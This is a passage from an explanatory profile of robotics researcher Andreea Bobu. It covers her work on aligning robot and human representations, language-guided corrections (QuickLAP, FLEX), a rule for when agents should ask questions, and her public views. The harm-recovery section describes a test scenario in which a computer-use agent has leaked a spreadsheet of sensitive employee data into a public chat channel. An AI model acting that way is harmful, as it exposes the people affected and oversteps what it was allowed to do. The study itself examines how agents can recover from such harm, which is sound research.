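The robot observes a situation through its sensors as oR, and the person observes the same situation through their senses as oH. The functions φR and φH turn these observations into the robot's and the person's representations. F is a matrix that translates the robot's representation into the person's, using only weighted sums. The squared term measures the error that remains after translation, the sum covers every possible sequence of states, and "min" selects the F with the smallest total error. The last term subtracts a penalty of λ for each dimension of the robot's representation, dim(ΦR). Higher scores are better, and the penalty applies even when the translation is perfect.

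In an invented example, a person cares only about the distance between a cup and a laptop, which is 1, 2 and 3 in three situations. One robot records it as 10, 20 and 30. Multiplying by 0.1 recovers the person's values exactly, so with λ = 0.1 this robot scores −0.1. A second robot records the same distance and three irrelevant quantities, and scores −0.4. A third records only the cup's height, which is 2 every time. Its best translation is a constant 2, with errors of 1, 0 and 1, so it scores −2.1. The ranking depends on λ, which the designer has to choose. At λ = 1, the second robot scores −4 and the third −3, so the robot that records nothing about the laptop ranks above the one that records the relevant distance.

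The error term covers the first requirement and the size penalty covers the second. Restricting F to weighted sums addresses the third, because a simple translation takes fewer examples to learn. The fourth has no term of its own, but Bobu and colleagues argued that it follows almost automatically if people can understand the translation, because a robot that can translate its representation can show them labelled examples of what it has learned.

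Nobody can calculate this score for a real person, because a person's representation is hidden, or search through every representation a robot might have. The paper states that "we do not offer a practical solution" to the formula and instead presents it as a common standard for judging methods that approximate it.

They used that standard to review more than 100 papers and concluded that better structure improves alignment but always requires more human effort. A robot that learns from raw camera images has all the information it needs but may require thousands of demonstrations for each task. A list of features needs less data and is easier to inspect, but people have to supply every feature. A learned embedding avoids that list, though someone must still design a training task that brings out the right information. Graphs of objects and their relations are easy to read but take a lot of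 work to build and maintain.

The evidence for this trade-off is more limited than the number of papers suggests. Bobu and colleagues found few studies that measured alignment. They discussed three, including the FERL journal paper and SIRL, and none of them tested graphs. The FERL results also show that structure helps only when the features are good. Learning with well-taught features had about a third of the error of learning from the raw state, while learning with noisy features did about as badly as learning from the raw state.

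### Fellowships and ties to MIT

Apple named Bobu a PhD Scholar in artificial intelligence and machine learning in 2021. The two-year fellowship had an annual stipend of $45,000. Bobu also lists a 2019 Cadence scholarship for women in technology and three selective workshops for early-career researchers: HRI Pioneers in 2020, and RSS Pioneers and Rising Stars in EECS in 2022. FERL was a finalist for the best paper award at the 2021 Human-Robot Interaction conference.

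Her research connections with MIT resumed while she was still at Berkeley. The earliest joint paper with Peng on her CV is a 2022 workshop paper with the same title as her later dissertation. In it, Bobu and Peng proposed that a robot should learn a representation from the person before learning the task. They added that a robot may have the right feature but have learned it badly, in which case it should ask for more examples rather than a new feature. Distinguishing a badly learned feature from a missing one was still an open problem.

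In her dissertation, Bobu thanked Peng for helping to "crystallize vague abstract ideas into math" and Shah for her guidance. She also worked with Peng, Shah, Agrawal and others on *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, a 2023 paper about how people can help a robot adjust its behaviour after training. According to her CV, she gave a talk in MIT's New Trends in Aerospace seminar series in 2022 and a department seminar there in 2023.

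## The AI Institute and the MIT research group, 2023–2026

Bobu accepted a faculty post at MIT in 2023 but did not start until autumn 2024. In between, she was a research scientist at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute (now the Robotics & AI Institute), from August 2023 to July 2024 according to an older CV of hers. She then joined AeroAstro as Boeing Assistant Professor and became a member of CSAIL. She was still an assistant professor in November 2026, when Chu (2026) reported on her lab's newest work in *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*.

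### The CLEAR Lab

In her *Advising Philosophy Statement*, Bobu gives the lab three themes: getting the right data to train robots and other agents, helping people and robots arrive at a shared representation of a task, and measuring the misalignment caused by a poor model of human behaviour. All three continue her doctoral research.

Bobu's 2025 CV lists three doctoral students, three master's students and four undergraduates in her group. She hopes to reach about eight to ten doctoral students, and wants roughly half to come from robotics or human studies and half from machine learning more broadly. She meets each student for at least half an hour in most weeks and takes an active part in every project. She expects about one solid conference paper a year from each student, but adds that "good research takes time".

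Bobu teaches a course on autonomy and decision-making with Nick Roy, who taught her when she was an undergraduate. In spring 2025 she also taught a course on algorithms for human-robot interaction.

Bobu lists three MIT awards she won in 2025, each for a research proposal. The Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing award was for aligning robots through several kinds of communication, and the Generative AI Impact Consortium award was for making robot learning more efficient. The MIT Energy Initiative award was for robots that learn from human operators how to maintain renewable-energy infrastructure. Her website also lists an Amazon Research Award and a manufacturing award with John Liu.

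She has also mentored for MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. MATS's *AI Agency* lists her as the primary mentor of a stream with Andi Peng, her collaborator since Berkeley.

### Combining a push with a remark

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), on which Bobu was senior author, combined physical corrections with verbal remarks. Physical corrections are precise but ambiguous. If a driver steers an automated car away from a traffic cone, the car also leaves the centre of its lane, and a system that learns only from the steering may give less weight to staying in the lane. The remark "Stay away from the cones" identifies the right feature but doesn't specify how far away to stay.

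After a correction, the software calculates ΔΦ, the amount by which the correction changed each feature. It sends these numbers to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, along with the person's words, the current reward weights and a description of the scene. A first call to the model marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. A second call returns two numbers per feature:

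- a shift μ, the proposed change in the feature's weight
- a confidence m between 0 and 1, for how clearly the words specify that change

If someone shouts "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, the model may mark both features as relevant, with small shifts and moderate confidence. If the person says "Stay away from cones" instead, the model should mark only one feature as relevant, with a large shift and high confidence.

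QuickLAP treats μ as a noisy measurement of the change the person wants. The variance of that measurement, s, falls as confidence rises. One formula the team suggests is s = k(1 − m)/(ε + m), where k sets the scale and ε is a tiny constant. A further number, Λ, controls how strongly a weight resists change, and is low for relevant features and high for the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the most probable new weight for each feature:

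θ′ = θ + (s · ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ · s + 1)

In an invented example, steering away from a cone changes the cone feature by +0.5 and the lane feature by −0.5. The language model marks only the cone as relevant and proposes a shift of 2 for it. Suppose Λ is 1 for the cone and 100 for the lane, k is 1, and ε is negligible. At a confidence of 0.9, s is 0.11 and the cone's weight rises by 1.85, mostly because of the words. At a confidence of 0.1, s is 9 and the weight rises by 0.65, close to the 0.5 from the steering alone. If confidence for the lane is also 0.1, with no proposed shift, its weight falls by 0.005, compared with 0.5 from the steering alone.

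At full confidence the robot uses the language model's number, and at zero confidence it reverts to the older, physical-only rule. The method needs reliable confidence scores, which the team assumed without testing directly. The correction can also count twice, since the language model has already seen ΔΦ when it proposes μ.

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with simulated people. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned and true weights, after putting both on the same scale. For an arm carrying an object around an obstacle, the error was 0.102 with physical corrections alone and 0.044 with QuickLAP. On a simulated two-lane road with a cone and a puddle, QuickLAP reduced the error from 0.594 to 0.076. A version that used the remark only to pick which features the steering could change reached 0.303, so the proposed shifts accounted for much of the gain.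 The abstract gives a reduction of over 70%, which holds for the road but not for the arm, where the error fell by 56%.

In simulation, the physical term in the formula added almost nothing. Without it, the method did about as well on the arm (0.043) and on the most complicated road (0.202, against 0.206 for the full method). The language model's prompt still included the correction, however, and the model did worse when the team removed that too.

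Twelve expert users then corrected a real Franka arm while speaking, with similar results. The difference appeared with 15 non-experts, who used a steering wheel to correct a simulated car. Each tried the full method, the version without the physical term, and physical corrections alone. The full method had significantly lower error than the other two, and participants ranked it first. They found it more understandable and collaborative than physical corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

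The team attributes this to real people speaking less neatly than simulated ones. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no single feature, so more of the information had to come from their steering. One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, but the weights still did not shift the wrong way. Another said "coin" for "cone", and the language model inferred the meaning from the scene.

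Before each trial, the experimenters showed participants the driving they should teach, so the study measured how well people could convey a given goal rather than a preference of their own. Another limitation was the delay of roughly three to six seconds to record, transcribe and interpret a remark, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 40 to 80 metres. The team expected smaller models running in parallel to bring the delay below a second.

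QuickLAP can adjust only the features already on its list, the same restriction that led Bobu to work on feature teaching at Berkeley. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a person's words to edit the list by adding a feature, broadening one or masking an irrelevant one. In a simulation that Chu describes, a person types "Don't spill on the laptop!" and the arm keeps its coffee away from a nearby phone as well. Unlike QuickLAP, FLEX does not use what a remark implies about feature weights, as in "Stay even further away from the laptop". The team has not yet run a full user study with a physical robot responding to each correction.

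Another of the lab's methods, Masked IRL, applies language models to demonstrations. It expands "stay close" into "stay close to the surface of the table", for example, and then ignores details that seem irrelevant. Shipps reports in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (2026) that Masked IRL needed nearly five times less demonstration data. The US Department of Defense and the Tata Group, the latter through the MIT consortium award, helped fund the method, according to MIT AeroAstro.

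### When an agent should ask

Two of Bobu's 2026 papers study language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight or operating a computer, and do not involve robots. The lab still works mainly on robotics, with five papers accepted at that year's two big robotics conferences, but many of the same questions apply to agents. In Bobu's Berkeley work on situational confidence, a robot that could not explain a person's push could stop and ask what the person meant. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies when a question is worth the interruption. Most of the team was at Cambridge University, and Bobu supervised the work jointly with Nigel Collier.

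The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. V(b) is the expected payoff of the best action under its current beliefs b. For a possible question q, the agent imagines each answer y, updates its beliefs to b_y, and works out how well it could then act:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

It asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. A language model supplies all the probabilities.

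Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that a traveller wants the cheapest flight and a 40% chance that she wants the direct one. The right booking earns 10 points and the wrong one earns none, so booking the cheapest flight now earns 6 on average. A question that reveals which flight she wants raises this to 10, a gain of 4. If the right booking earned only 1 point, the same question would gain 0.4. If asking takes away 1 point, the agent should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below some threshold would treat the two cases alike, because its confidence is 60% in both.

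Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing animals, diagnosing diseases from real doctor-patient conversations, recommending flights and shopping online from vague requests. They compared it with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to ask, or used a confidence threshold. The rule matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the team had tuned the rivals for each condition. Scores for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the combined animal and disease task show where it failed:

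| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

At the highest cost, the agent would have done better by asking nothing. This should not happen on average if the probabilities are accurate, because the agent asks only when it expects to gain. The likely cause is the language model's estimates, which the team found less reliable for diseases than for animals.

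The rule can also make the agent ask too few questions, because it counts only the gain from the next one. With 100 equally likely animals and 1 point for a correct guess, a perfect yes-or-no question raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, which adds 0.01 points to the expected score. If each question deducts 0.05 points, the agent would give up immediately, although seven such questions would identify the animal for a total deduction of 0.35 points. A language model rarely starts with such even probabilities, so the problem may be milder in practice.

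The experimenters set the penalty for asking a question themselves and made it the same for every question. A real user would probably find the tenth question more annoying than the first, and measuring that would require a study with people.

### Recovering from harm

*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about what an agent should do after it has caused damage. In one test case, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It could delete the message, check who still has access, tell the people affected, or do all of these. Bobu was the senior author, MATS supported the collaboration, and her Amazon award supplied computing credits.

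A language model wrote the scenarios and recovery plans. The team first showed pairs of plans to 20 people with programming skills and asked which they preferred and why. The team used 40 written responses to identify eight criteria, including speed, focus on the core problem, side harms, and respect for the user's choices. They then collected 1,130 comparisons from 230 people, who rated both plans on each criterion and picked the better one.

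Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to find out which criteria mattered. For a choice between two plans, this regression has the same form as the Boltzmann model in Bobu's robot papers, with the criteria as features. Overall, people favoured fast, targeted plans over thorough ones. The weights changed with the situation, with communication and user choice counting for more in mental-health settings and speed for more in urban routing.

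Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was low. Cohen's kappa was 0.15, which for an evenly balanced choice between two plans means agreeing about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that people have different values. It could equally mean that the comparisons were hard or that some people answered carelessly, and one rating from each person is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

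The team used the comparisons to train a small language model to score plans. They tested it on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans, the small model picked one, and the agent carried it out. In a second version, a larger model, GPT-4.1, picked the plan using the eight written criteria. Human judges compared the results with those of the same agent working without either model's help.

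On a scale like the one for chess ratings, the trained model added 120 points and the written criteria added 75. Judges would therefore prefer the trained version to the unaided agent about 67% of the time, and the version with written criteria about 61% of the time. Both improvements were statistically significant. But the unaided agent did not choose among ten plans, and the team did not test an agent that picked one of its ten at random. Some of the gain may come from generating several plans, however one is chosen. The 45-point gap between the two aided versions is better evidence that learning from human judgments helps, though it means judges would prefer the trained version only about 56% of the time.

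All the tests also assumed that the harm had already been detected. The team warned that recovery tools could weaken the incentive to prevent harm, and that some damage is irreversible.

### Public statements

Such low agreement fits a point Bobu often makes in public. She told Woods that people are "imperfect, messy, and biased" and that engineers should not treat their data "as coming from an oracle". She proposes making good data easier to give, with better interfaces and more intuitive ways of teaching, or cleaning up existing data. She put it more bluntly in her 2024 TEDxMIT talk: "we are the problem. Humans." She argued that robots do well in closed environments but struggle once people add uncertainty.

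She is enthusiastic about language models because they can interpret ordinary speech and already contain everyday knowledge, such as the steps in making a bowl of cereal. She was more cautious about home robots in a 2024 podcast, MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Singh Bobu Final Show*. She said that autonomy still required a lot of human input and that "nobody is going to have time to keep training the robot". She also worried about cameras and microphones in the home, and about the hardware, which cost tens of thousands of dollars for most robots.

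In their MATS description, she and Peng extended the concern of her Berkeley work to AI systems in general, writing that misaligned representations lead to "unintended, unexpected, and even catastrophic behavior". They saw little principled work on measuring misalignment in large language models. They also left open whether an AI system should always assume that the human is right or debate with the human until they agree.

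Her most contestable claim is about the large collections of demonstrations that companies use to train robots. She told Woods she found it hard to believe that anyone could capture the variety of homes and people "just by collecting demonstrations in a factory". Two households may load a dishwasher differently and both be right, but a part on a production line goes in the same place whoever is on shift, so success there would not refute her.

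Robots also still struggle in homes for more basic reasons. In December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots had yet taken on.

FLEX offers a better argument against her. Its language model inferred that coffee should be kept away from phones without anyone demonstrating it in a home. If a robot can learn most of what households have in common from text, it might leave the factory needing only a few corrections from each owner. Bobu would probably welcome this, since she promotes language models as a source of free human knowledge, and her doubt was about demonstrations alone. The owner would still have to teach the robot preferences that vary between people, and FLEX's simulations cannot show how many corrections that would take in a real home.
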